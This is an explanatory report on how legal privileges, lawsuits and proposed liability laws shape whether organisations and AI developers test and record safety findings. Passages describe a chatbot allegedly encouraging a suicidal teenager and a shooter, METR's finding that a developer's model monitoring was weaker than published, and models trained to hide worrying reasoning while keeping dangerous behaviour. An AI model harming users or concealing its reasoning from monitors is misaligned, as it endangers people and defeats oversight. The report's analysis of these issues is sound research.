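The Ninth Circuit thought that fear of disclosure was more likely to discourage a candid study after an accident than a routine review before one. In the interviews about security breaches, lawyers also described far more reluctance to write reports after a breach than to run tests before one.

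By 2017, no federal appeals court had recognised the self-critical analysis privilege, according to a survey of the case law in *Lund v. City of Rockford et al* (2017), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. The judge thought the Supreme Court had ended the debate in 1990, when it refused to let a university withhold confidential reviews of its professors from a discrimination investigation. The university had argued that disclosure would make reviewers less frank, which is also the main argument for the privilege.

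*Lund* concerned an 88-page police report on a citizen's complaint. The judge reasoned that an investigator who wants an officer disciplined has to explain why in full, while one who doesn't will clear the officer and so create no damaging document. The second half of this reasoning partly supports the concern that the risk of lawsuits discourages candid reports, because an investigator worried about a lawsuit could clear the officer for that reason.

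A few judges have accepted the privilege for accident reviews. After a tanker and a lobster boat collided in 2015, the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts let the tanker's owner withhold the evaluative parts of its investigation, provided that it had kept the report confidential, but required it to hand over the facts. The owner said that an international treaty had required the investigation, so its opponent argued that disclosure could not deter future ones. The judge replied in *In re Block Island Fishing* (2018) that a company that has to investigate may still not be thorough or candid. A company with a duty to test could likewise fail to keep a useful record.

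Few companies can count on a judge to protect their safety reviews. McGuireWoods' *New York City's "Peer Review" Privilege and Alligators in the Sewers* describes a March 2026 ruling in which a federal court in New York refused to let the city withhold a review of a suicide in custody. Organisations can instead seek protection for a review by running it through a lawyer, as hacked companies do. The San Diego sheriff's department protected its reviews of jail deaths this way in *Greer v. County of San Diego* (2025). However, California's auditor had complained that the department's review board ignored natural deaths, partly because they carried little legal risk.

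### Aviation: reports to an agency that cannot punish

On December 1, 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

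The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began collecting reports of such mistakes in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. The space agency NASA, which has no power over them, took over in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send reports to its Aviation Safety Reporting System. They give their names so that NASA's analysts can call them with questions. NASA then removes the identifying details and publishes many of the reports in a searchable public database.

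The FAA gives people who report to NASA two kinds of protection. Its regulations bar it from using a report as evidence in an enforcement action. If it learns of the violation in another way, such as from radar, it can record the violation but will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence, as long as the pilot reported to NASA within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately, and has had no other violation in the past five years. Accidents, crimes and cases that reveal a lack of competence are excluded.

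NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and roughly 8,000 a month shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic, and the total has passed two million. This is good evidence that people will report their own mistakes in writing when doing so reduces their risk of punishment. But part of the growth came from heavier air traffic, online forms and airlines' own reporting programmes, which forward reports to NASA. It is also impossible to tell from the number of reports how many mistakes people still keep to themselves.

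The scheme protects employees from a regulator, but it doesn't protect an airline or a manufacturer from passengers' lawsuits. A pilot's report of misreading an altitude also differs from a record of an employer's decision to reject a safer aircraft. An AI developer's engineers might use a similar system to report dangerous behaviour in a model, but their employer would still have the same reasons to worry about its own files.

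### Hospitals: two records of one fall

Congress gave hospitals a protection from lawsuits that pilots' employers lack. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can join a patient safety organization, which collects reports of medical errors from its members and advises them. An analysis that the hospital prepares for the organization and sends to it becomes "patient safety work product".

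Under *§ 299b–22* of the U.S. Code, injured patients can't obtain patient safety work product in a lawsuit or use it as evidence, and regulators can't use it to discipline a doctor. A judge may release it for a criminal trial if it contains evidence of a crime and that evidence isn't reasonably available elsewhere. A hospital may not punish an employee for reporting in good faith. It can also share the material with researchers or its accreditor, within limits, and keep the privilege. Lenders, by contrast, lose their self-test privilege if they share results in this way.

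The privilege doesn't cover medical records, bills or other original records. It also excludes information that a hospital collects separately from the reporting scheme, even if the hospital sends a copy to its patient safety organization.

In May 2022, Marietta Jones fell in a Kentucky hospital and broke her hip. She doesn't remember the fall. The hospital had an eight-page incident report from the same day and a 40-page analysis of the causes. In *Baptist Healthcare System, Inc. v. Kitchen* (2025), the Supreme Court of Kentucky let Jones have the incident report but not the analysis. State regulations require hospitals to track incidents, so the hospital would have needed the report anyway.

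The trial judge had ordered the hospital to hand over the facts in the analysis as well, because Jones's medical record didn't mention how or where she fell. An appeals court blocked that part of the order, and the Supreme Court of Kentucky upheld that decision. The justices found no exception in the Act for facts, even when a patient needs them, but noted that Jones could question witnesses and ask for other documents. The privilege is therefore stronger than work-product protection, which an opponent can overcome by showing need.

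Hospitals value legal protection for safety reviews. For *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019), the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) surveyed 600 hospitals, of which 79 percent responded. It found that 59 percent worked with a patient safety organization. Of those, 83 percent called the legal protections a very important reason for doing so, while 87 percent cited the chance to learn from the organization's analysis and 94 percent cited the chance to improve safety. Hospitals could give several reasons, so the survey doesn't show how many would not have joined without the protections. Nearly all the hospitals that had not joined said the programme duplicated other safety work.

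Eighty percent of participating hospitals said feedback from patient safety organizations had helped prevent harm, but national rates of patient harm have hardly improved. HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) reports that 27 percent of hospitalised patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, suffered harm in 2008, before the scheme could have had much effect. The figure was 25 percent in 2018. Hospitals' own reporting and surveillance systems missed 49 percent of these events, although most hospitals in the sample worked with a patient safety organization.

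A hospital can't analyse a mistake it never noticed, even if the law protects the analysis. These figures are strong evidence that a privilege alone doesn't make an organisation find its mistakes. The privilege may still have helped, because hospitals might have found even fewer mistakes without it. HHS OIG notes that there is little research on whether the programme as a whole has made patients safer.

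The privilege might have worked better if hospitals had trusted it. An Illinois court protected pharmacy incident reports in 2012, but the highest courts of Kentucky and Florida later refused to protect reports that state law required. Faben, a lawyer who defends health care facilities, considers the results so uneven that the privilege is "little better than no privilege at all" (Faben, 2024). The HHS OIG review found that continuing legal uncertainty makes some hospitals reluctant to share data for national use.

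Besides fear of lawsuits, incompatible reporting formats also limited sharing. Between 2010 and 2022, only 3 to 13 patient safety organizations sent data to the national database each year. In the HHS OIG survey, 31 of 74 organizations couldn't contribute because they didn't use the standard reporting format.

### Environmental audits: immunity and inspection

A factory that audits its own pollution may discover that it has been breaking the law. Judges have given these audits little protection. Adams and Reese's *Scope of Privilege for Environmental Compliance Audits* cites federal courts that refused in 1990 and 2022 to recognise a self-critical analysis privilege for such audits. Companies therefore turned to state legislatures. Oregon passed the first audit privilege law in 1993, and more than 20 states soon adopted similar laws.

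State environmental audit laws offer two benefits. A privilege keeps the audit report out of lawsuits and enforcement cases. An immunity reduces or removes the penalty if the company reports a violation and fixes it. Some states offer both. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed the privileges, but in 1995 it adopted its own policy of reducing penalties. A company that finds a violation through an audit, reports it promptly and corrects it can avoid the punitive part of the fine. The EPA can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the law, and the policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm.

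The most direct test of the state laws, published by the National Conference of State Legislatures in 1998, compared factories in states with and without them. It found no clear difference in how much the factories audited. The result counts against the disincentive claim, but it is old and relies on companies' own reports. States with many companies reluctant to audit may also have been more likely to pass the laws, which could hide a real effect.

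Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations under the EPA's policy if they had immunity from prosecution for those violations, or if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them. Regulators tend to inspect places where they expect trouble, so inspected facilities may have had more violations to report. Still, the link with inspections fits the evidence from lending, where banks documented their searches mainly because examiners would ask about them.

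Companies may choose to disclose only the harmless findings of an audit. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found that the violations companies disclosed to the EPA were typically minor compared with those the agency found itself. However, in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that companies that disclosed violations went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. This suggests that the disclosures were not just for show, though companies already trying to improve may have been more willing to disclose.

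### Penalties, secrecy and names

These schemes combine protection from penalties, secrecy in lawsuits and the removal of names in different ways:

| Rule or scheme | Protection | What an injured person can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 407 | Juries can't treat a later repair as proof of fault | Earlier tests; usually the study behind the repair |
| NASA's reporting system | NASA removes names; the FAA waives some penalties | Accident investigations; the airline's own records |
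| Patient Safety Act | Secrecy in lawsuits and disciplinary cases | Medical records; reports that the law requires; witnesses |
| State audit privileges | Secrecy in lawsuits and enforcement cases | Underlying facts from other sources |
| EPA audit policy | Lower penalties | The audit, unless a state privilege or other protection applies |

Relief from penalties has the best evidence behind it. Pilots send NASA thousands of reports a month under a scheme that offers such relief, and factories with immunity disclosed more violations. In both settings, the people who reported also had reason to fear that a regulator would find the problem anyway, and leniency gives a company little reason to report a problem if it doesn't expect to be caught.

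The evidence for keeping safety reviews secret in lawsuits is weaker. Hospitals say they value this secrecy, and the breach investigators' experience suggests that it could produce fuller reports after an accident. But environmental audit laws had no clear effect on auditing, and hospitals with access to a strong privilege still miss about half of the harm they cause.

The effect of removing names is harder to assess because NASA combines it with relief from penalties. It also depends on how an agency removes them. NASA's analysts can question a reporter before deleting the name, but the contractor for the hospital database receives reports second-hand and found that removing identities made the data less useful. The government launched the database's public website in June 2019, almost 14 years after Congress passed the Act.

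The main objection to keeping safety reviews secret is that injured people lose evidence. The Ninth Circuit warned that a privilege for manufacturers' safety reviews would put "a nearly insurmountable barrier" in front of plaintiffs who need to prove malice. Reviews are often the only evidence of what managers knew about a danger and how they responded. NASA's system largely avoids this problem because it excludes accidents, and the EPA's policy largely avoids it because it reduces only what a company owes the government. Rule 407 excludes evidence of repairs made after an injury but leaves available most evidence of what the company knew beforehand.

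Because the Patient Safety Act protects hospitals' safety analyses, injured patients depend on other records for evidence. Jones received the incident report because Kentucky required the hospital to keep one. A patient whose injury is among the 49 percent that hospitals fail to capture may have neither an incident report nor an analysis. People harmed by AI might likewise have neither if legislators protected developers' safety analyses without also requiring basic logs and incident reports.

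Waiving penalties would leave the evidence available to the chatbot user's family intact, but it would do little to protect the developer from the lawsuit it fears. Regulators can waive their own fines, as the FAA and the EPA do, but they can't waive damages that a jury awards to someone else. AI proposals modelled on these schemes therefore have to deal with private lawsuits separately.

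## Lawsuits against AI developers and what the developers record

People suing AI developers have begun to use the companies' own tests, policies and deletions as evidence, though their allegations are still mostly unproven. The suits over chatbot injuries allege that safer alternatives existed. Two copyright disputes show how much of a developer's experiments and internal messages a court may expose.

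### The safer alternatives in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which then ran on the GPT-4o model. His parents sued OpenAI in August, in the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In October their lawyers, Edelson PC, filed a *First Amended Complaint*, which accuses OpenAI of replacing a safer design with a more dangerous one.

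The lawyers allege that from July 2022 OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm content with a reply such as "I can't answer that". On May 8, 2024, five days before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced the guidelines with the Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave. In conversations about mental health, the model was to give users crisis resources and encourage them to seek support, but it was not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on risky situations that call for extra care.

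The family argues that OpenAI could have kept the refusals, ended the conversations, alerted Adam's parents or sent him to human help. To show that a hard stop was feasible, the lawyers point out that ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text. They cite the transcript of a June 2025 hearing in the copyright litigation against OpenAI, using what the company said there about its safeguards as evidence of a safer alternative. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, but never stopped a conversation.

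If OpenAI used the refusal rule for almost two years, it would have trouble arguing that refusals were impossible. But the old rule may have been narrower than the family says. The guidelines defined self-harm content as content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" such acts, which may not cover a teenager saying that life feels meaningless. The complaint also gives two dates for the rule's removal, May 2024 in one passage and February 2025 in another.

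A flat refusal is not obviously the safest reply either. The family cites a September 2025 letter in which clinicians recommended that ChatGPT tell suicidal users it is not human and direct them to someone they trust or a crisis line. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT told Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later wrote that tighter restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful to many people without mental health problems. A jury would learn more from a comparison of how users fared under each design than from either side's argument. If such a comparison exists, OpenAI probably has it.

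### A week of testing and a later retest

The family also alleges that OpenAI tested GPT-4o too little. According to the complaint, Altman moved the launch forward to May 13, 2024, to beat a Google event by one day, which cut months of planned safety evaluation to a week. He allegedly overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. The lawyers rely on press reports and remarks by employees, one of whom said, "We basically failed at the process."

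Other plaintiffs make the same accusation, for example in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), but they quote the same employee, so their complaints add little evidence. Even if the allegation is true, it hardly supports the disincentive claim, because the alleged motive was competition with Google and the launch came 15 months before the Raines sued. The plaintiffs also treat the short testing period as careless in itself, so a developer that tested less in response to these suits would give future plaintiffs an argument.

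A test that OpenAI ran later may have hurt it more. In August 2025, it released GPT-5 with a system card, a report on a model's tests and known risks, which included GPT-4o's results for comparison. In a category covering self-harm instructions, GPT-4o had a perfect score when testers sent one harmful request at a time, but scored 73.5 percent in conversations with several turns. The lawyers compared the two figures and accused OpenAI of having "manufactured the illusion of perfect safety scores".

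OpenAI could have prevented them from making this argument by publishing only GPT-5's results, but readers would then have had a harder time judging whether the new model was safer. This is the clearest example in the chatbot suits of a safety comparison that became evidence against the company that made it. However, the card doesn't prove that OpenAI had never tested GPT-4o in longer conversations. It may have done so without recording the results or without publishing them.

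The difference matters because the family wants punitive damages, and a test from August 2025 can't show what OpenAI knew in April. *News Alert* (2025), a summary of the amended complaint, describes the family's theory as intentional misconduct instead of reckless indifference. *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (Ostrovsky, 2025) explains that, to succeed, the family will have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them.

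The same problem affects two of the company's public admissions. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that it was working on a remedy. OpenAI said it had learned this "over time" but gave no date. The complaint also quotes its admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", which referred to an update released two weeks after Adam died.

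OpenAI published another such comparison on October 27, 2025, five days after the amended complaint, even though earlier ones had been quoted in court. It reported that in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated GPT-5 gave the desired response 91 percent of the time, against 77 percent for the previous version. This is only modest evidence against the disincentive claim, because OpenAI had already adopted the safer version and so, as in the worked example, had less to fear from the record.

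### What the courts have decided so far

In early 2026, a judge grouped about a dozen California cases against OpenAI into one proceeding in San Francisco. One is the suit by the family of Zane Shamblin, 23, which makes similar claims about GPT-4o. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) treats that suit as an early test of product liability law for AI. The judge paused the cases until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The plaintiffs can now share discovery, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). A single damaging test report could affect every case in the group.

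Few rulings have concerned safety tests. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, because a parallel state case would not resolve all the claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). That month, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a user's account blocked until May 6 after his ex-girlfriend sued the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

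An earlier case began after a Florida teenager died and his mother sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the claims proceed and treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury saw the companies' test records.

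A woman suing OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has also defended itself in this case by arguing that it could not have known what he planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This defense concerns a customer's intentions rather than the model, but closer monitoring would make it harder to sustain. The 377 alleged flags in the Raine case show how safety software can supply evidence that the company using it had notice of a danger.

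Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe 13 complaints filed on October 13 and 14, eight of them by state attorneys general who share the same outside lawyers. Florida had already sued in June. The main accusation is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims while rushing releases without enough testing. As with the deception claims against Meta, OpenAI could reduce the risk of such claims without testing less.

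Iowa adds a separate claim about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents, AI systems that act on a user's behalf, so the testing itself is part of the alleged wrongdoing. The states cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Such a claim could discourage a developer from running dangerous tests, but it might equally lead the developer to contain them better. A record of the precautions would then help its defence.

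Each of the nine state suits is in a different court, and the judges may disagree about which internal documents OpenAI can withhold, as judges did over Meta's research. As of December 1, 2026, the families suing in San Francisco did not yet know whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

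### Meta's experiments with pirated books

The best example of an AI developer's ablations in court comes from a copyright case, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms*, rather than a safety case. A group of authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books, many of which Meta had downloaded from Library Genesis, an online collection of pirated works.

Meta's researchers had tested whether those books were useful by training versions of a model with and without some of them and comparing the scores. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that the books improved results by roughly 5 percent on some standard tests. The experiments supported the authors' argument that Meta should have paid for the books, because they showed that Meta had measured the books' value. Meta's expert answered that any single book changed performance by less than 0.06 percent, no more than random noise. Both sides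 relied on the same kind of evidence, and the result depended on whether they measured one book or a whole collection.

The court also made Meta disclose employees' messages about the pirated books. Meta asked to black out large parts of the documents, but Judge Vince Chhabria refused in January 2025, writing that the request was "designed to avoid negative publicity" and not to protect business secrets. In one passage Meta wanted to black out, an employee worried that press coverage of the pirated data would weaken the company's position with regulators.

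Meta still won the main claim, despite its embarrassing records. Chhabria ruled in June 2025 that training on these authors' books was fair use, mainly because they had offered no meaningful evidence that it harmed the market for their work. His opinion recounts that a Meta executive had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, and that the company used the pirated books after employees took the question to Zuckerberg.

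*Kadrey* shows how easily an ablation in a developer's research files can become evidence in a lawsuit. It can't show how a jury would treat a rejected safety measure, because no rule in the case obliged Meta to adopt a safer alternative. The family in the chatbot example could use an ablation on self-harm conversations as the plaintiffs used Meta's, but it would prove much more, because one of the two versions compared would itself be a possible safer design.

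### OpenAI's deleted datasets

OpenAI had also trained early models on books from Library Genesis. It deleted two datasets of these books in 2022, before it released ChatGPT and before any author sued. When authors later asked why, OpenAI first said it had stopped using the data, then argued that its reasons for deleting the datasets were privileged.

In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who was handling discovery in the combined copyright cases in New York, ordered OpenAI to hand over internal messages about the deletion, including messages with its lawyers and a Slack channel called "excise-libgen". Wang found that most of the Slack messages did not ask for legal advice. She also held that OpenAI could not give a reason for the deletion and then call that reason privileged, or claim to have acted in good faith while withholding evidence of what it believed. OpenAI said it would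 appeal.

The authors wanted the messages because damages for copying depend partly on what the infringer knew. US copyright law allows up to $150,000 for each work if the infringement was wilful, and normally no more than $30,000 if it was not. Deleting the books did not remove the risk, because employees had discussed the deletion in writing. An AI developer's fear of punitive damages over a rejected safety measure is similar, since evidence of what the developer knew can increase the damages.

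The deletion may have been innocent, since companies often discard data they no longer use, and the court did not decide otherwise in its order. The datasets were also training data, not safety test results. The dispute is good evidence that deleting a record can cause trouble for a developer, but not that AI developers delete safety records. The larger copyright case continues. In 2026, the parties asked for a November 6 deadline to finish their written arguments for a ruling without trial, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a site that follows such suits.

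The same litigation changed what OpenAI kept about its users. The company normally removes a chat within about 30 days of a user deleting it. In May 2025, Wang ordered it to preserve these chats as possible evidence, though it could not recover those it had already erased. The duty to save new chats lasted until late September. In January 2026, the district judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymised chats.

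### System cards, safety cases and withheld evidence

Developers publish a large amount of test data without a court order. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all release system cards or similar reports for many of their models, but not always on release. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying the model was not at the frontier. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro several weeks before its model card. Both companies may have run tests without publishing the results.

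In November 2026, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced a more demanding kind of record, the safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. A useful safety case should explain which dangers remain and why the developer accepts them. It could therefore resemble the chatbot developer's launch form, or the memos in which lenders tell examiners why they rejected a less discriminatory model.

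A company that cared only about hiding evidence from plaintiffs would be unlikely to adopt this system while fighting so many lawsuits. But a policy can't show how frank the documents are. Engineers might list the alternatives they rejected, or lawyers might remove that list, as they do from reports on security breaches.

An outside review of Anthropic shows more clearly how what a developer publishes differs from what it has. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. In October, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published a review of the case for that conclusion. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently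 ruling out misalignment".

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. These led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring, an important safeguard, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But Anthropic had recorded the examples and shown them to an outsider that could criticise the company.

This is strong evidence that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, recorded examples it did not publish, but it does not show that Anthropic withheld them for fear of lawsuits. Developers have other reasons to keep such material private. For example, a detailed account of gaps in their monitoring could help someone exploit the gaps. A plaintiff could probably obtain the examples through discovery, so not publishing them would offer little protection from a lawsuit.

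### Why staff say research goes unpublished

Staff have complained about secrecy at AI developers. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies held substantial private information about their systems' risks and safeguards, and that broad confidentiality agreements prevented staff from voicing concerns. Miles Brundage, a senior policy adviser who left OpenAI that October, said its limits on publishing had become too much for him, though he thought some were reasonable.

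The reported reasons for these limits are mostly commercial. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. In December, Wired reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about research on AI's economic harms, and that staff had left partly for this reason. Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, told employees that because the company was itself releasing AI, it should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research about them.

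These accounts come from people with grievances or from unnamed sources, but in all of them researchers had results they could not easily publish. None describes anyone being told not to run a safety test or not to record its result. Developers would also still have reputational and competitive motives for restricting publication if legislators abolished every duty to adopt safer alternatives.

The best evidence that a major AI developer discouraged written records comes from an antitrust case. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. For years, Google had deleted employees' chats after 24 hours unless the employees turned history on, and it had trained them to copy lawyers into sensitive emails. Mehta said he was taken aback by how far the company went "to avoid creating a paper trail for regulators and litigants", but he did not punish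 it for the deleted chats.

Google's conduct makes it plausible that an AI developer would respond to legal risk by writing less down. However, Google's risk came from antitrust law, and the judge was concerned with business messages. A developer can also do without old chats more easily than safety tests, whose results engineers may need for the next model.

### How far the evidence reaches

The evidence about AI developers differs greatly among the four behaviours:

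| Behaviour | Closest evidence | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Not testing | The shortened safety testing of GPT-4o | Alleged, with competition as the motive |
| Testing without a record | Google's vanishing chats | A court criticised the practice, but the messages were not safety tests |
| Recording under a lawyer's direction | Legal advice to Meta's researchers on teenagers | Documented for social media; for AI models, only lawyers' recommendations to put red-teaming under privilege |
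| Recording without publishing | The examples Anthropic showed to METR | Documented |

Recording safety work without publishing it is therefore the only such practice documented at an AI laboratory, and neither METR nor the staff who gave accounts attribute it to a duty to adopt safer alternatives. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI do allege that there were safer alternatives, but they accuse the company of putting speed and users' attention ahead of safety, not of avoiding evidence.

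This absence of evidence is not very reassuring, because the Raine case is little more than a year old and advice from a developer's lawyers to drop a comparison would normally be privileged. The San Francisco plaintiffs may eventually obtain OpenAI's test plans from before and after August 2025. If the company stopped comparing the safety of different versions once families began to sue, those plans could reveal this, but the plaintiffs might still need employees' testimony to learn why.

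## AI liability laws that turn on alternatives and records

The families suing OpenAI rely on rules that courts developed for machines, drugs and cars. Lawmakers and campaigners have since written rules that explicitly cover AI. The newer rules differ most in how they treat a developer that never ran a safety test, or ran one and kept no record.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the US Senate in September 2025. It would let injured people and attorneys general sue AI developers in federal court on four grounds: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. Claimants would have to show that their claim was more likely true than not.

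For a design claim, the claimant would also have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed when the developer released the product. This wording is almost identical to the Restatement's. Because the bill lets states give stronger protection, Californians could probably still sue under *Barker*, which puts much of the burden of proof on the manufacturer.

The alternative-design rule applies regardless of what the developer knew. For warnings, the claimant must prove that the developer knew of the risk or reasonably should have foreseen it, given the scientific knowledge of the time. Ignorance alone is therefore not a defense to either claim. The bill also defines "design" to include testing, so a claimant could argue that careless testing was careless design.

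Under the fourth ground, a developer would be strictly liable even if it had "exercised all possible care". It is unclear whether the claimant would still need to show an alternative design, because the rule requiring one refers to the careless-design ground but uses the phrase "unreasonably dangerous", which belongs to the strict-liability ground. If courts did not require an alternative under strict liability, a developer would gain much less by never looking for one.

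A claimant also would not need to show a safer alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". That exception might cover a chatbot that encouraged suicide in most conversations about suicide. It is harder to apply to the hypothetical chatbot, whose released version gave a dangerous reply in 4.5 percent of simulated conversations.

The bill has no rule about keeping test records or about what a court should infer when they are missing. The ordinary federal rules would therefore apply, and under them a developer that never made a record would face no penalty.

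The bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even one over earlier conduct. Records that developers make now could therefore become evidence, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to worry before Congress votes. On August 3, 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the bill only as introduced.

A separate bill that Hawley announced in September 2026 could make a developer's actual knowledge matter more. It would make AI companies liable for reckless design, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Recklessness usually means consciously disregarding a risk, so unless the bill defines it more broadly, a developer that had looked for a danger would be easier to sue than one that had not. At a hearing the day after the announcement, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict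 liability instead.

Senate leaders were meanwhile discussing a duty to design AI products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, as Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. If the duty covered only known risks, developers would benefit from not looking for risks. But Senator Amy Klobuchar, one of the negotiators, also wanted developers to test their models with government experts, which would make it harder for them to remain unaware of risks. The talks had stalled by September 29, as Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

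### Alternatives from outside the company

The AI LEAD Act would not limit where a claimant finds the alternative design. In *Barker*, the alternative was a competitor's outriggers. The chatbot user's family could hire an expert to run 2,000 simulated conversations through the defendant's chatbot and a competitor's. If the competitor's gave 25 dangerous replies and the defendant's gave 90, the family would have evidence that a safer design was already on sale. A published paper might explain how to build a safer chatbot.

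A developer that keeps quiet about its own experiments is therefore only partly protected. Each published safety method raises the chance that a developer that has done no testing will be held responsible for missing an alternative. In the worked example, testing became cheaper than not testing once that chance exceeded 35 percent.

Outside evidence is still weaker than the engineer's report. Two companies' chatbots differ in hundreds of ways, so the expert might not be able to tell which difference made one safer, or whether the defendant could have copied it at a tolerable cost. The engineer's comparison isolated a single change and measured its cost. Researchers may have tested a published method only on small models, or published it after the defendant released its chatbot. The expert also needs access to the version the user talked to, which the developer may have withdrawn. To get punitive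 damages, the family would need to show that the developer's managers knew of the safer option, and none of this outside evidence would show that.

Keeping safety findings private protects a developer better if its competitors do the same. A developer that uses a safety method has little to lose by publishing it, since plaintiffs could cite it only against companies that don't use it. If a developer tested a method and rejected it, publishing the method would give plaintiffs evidence against the developer. The alternative-design rule may therefore encourage companies to publish the methods they adopt and hide the ones they reject.

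A court might also accept as "reasonable" a design that is harmful in other ways. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor that text for signs of dangerous behaviour. At the Senate hearing, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI testing group Apollo Research recommended preserving AI agents' written reasoning so that people can track what the agents do, Roll Call reported. If a developer trained its model to stop producing worrying reasoning, the model might give fewer dangerous replies in a plaintiff's test but keep some dangerous behaviour without showing signs of it. A jury concerned with one injured user might treat the training as an obvious improvement, and other developers might then adopt it to avoid being sued.

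The word "reasonable" lets the developer argue that an alternative's side effects make it a bad one, but the developer needs evidence of those side effects. If the hypothetical developer argued that its cautious chatbot abandoned lonely or grieving people, but had no study of those users, it would be asking the jury to trust its experts. A developer that fears being blamed for rejecting a bad alternative therefore has a reason to record why it was bad. Some side effects would probably not count, because the bill's definition of harm covers only harm to claimants. For example, it would not cover harm to AI models, although people who think models may have interests of their own might object to a design that treated them badly to make users slightly safer.

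### A model bill that makes testing part of the case

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures. The bill would treat the most capable AI models as products and require a court deciding whether one was defective to consider how well the developer had tested it. The testing should be reasonable in "scope, rigor, and independence" and include red-teaming, and the developer should repeat it after materially improving or retraining the model.

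The court would also consider whether the developer had kept records of its methods, its results and "any decisions to release notwithstanding identified risks". That last item closely describes the hypothetical launch form. The form would still help the family's case, but so would the developer's failure to keep one.

Under the AI LEAD Act, a developer that had not tested could wait for the claimant to find an alternative elsewhere, but under the model bill the claimant could use the lack of testing as evidence of a defect. Following common industry practice would not be a complete defence, so developers could not rely on all doing equally little testing to protect themselves. However, the bill only adds to a state's existing law, so the family might still have to prove a reasonable alternative design in a state that requires one.

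The bill would require developers to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years after releasing a model. If a developer could not produce them, the court could draw an adverse inference, assuming that the missing records would have hurt the developer's case. Unlike the federal rule on lost electronic records, the model bill requires no intent to deprive an opponent of evidence. It would also apply to a developer that never made the records.

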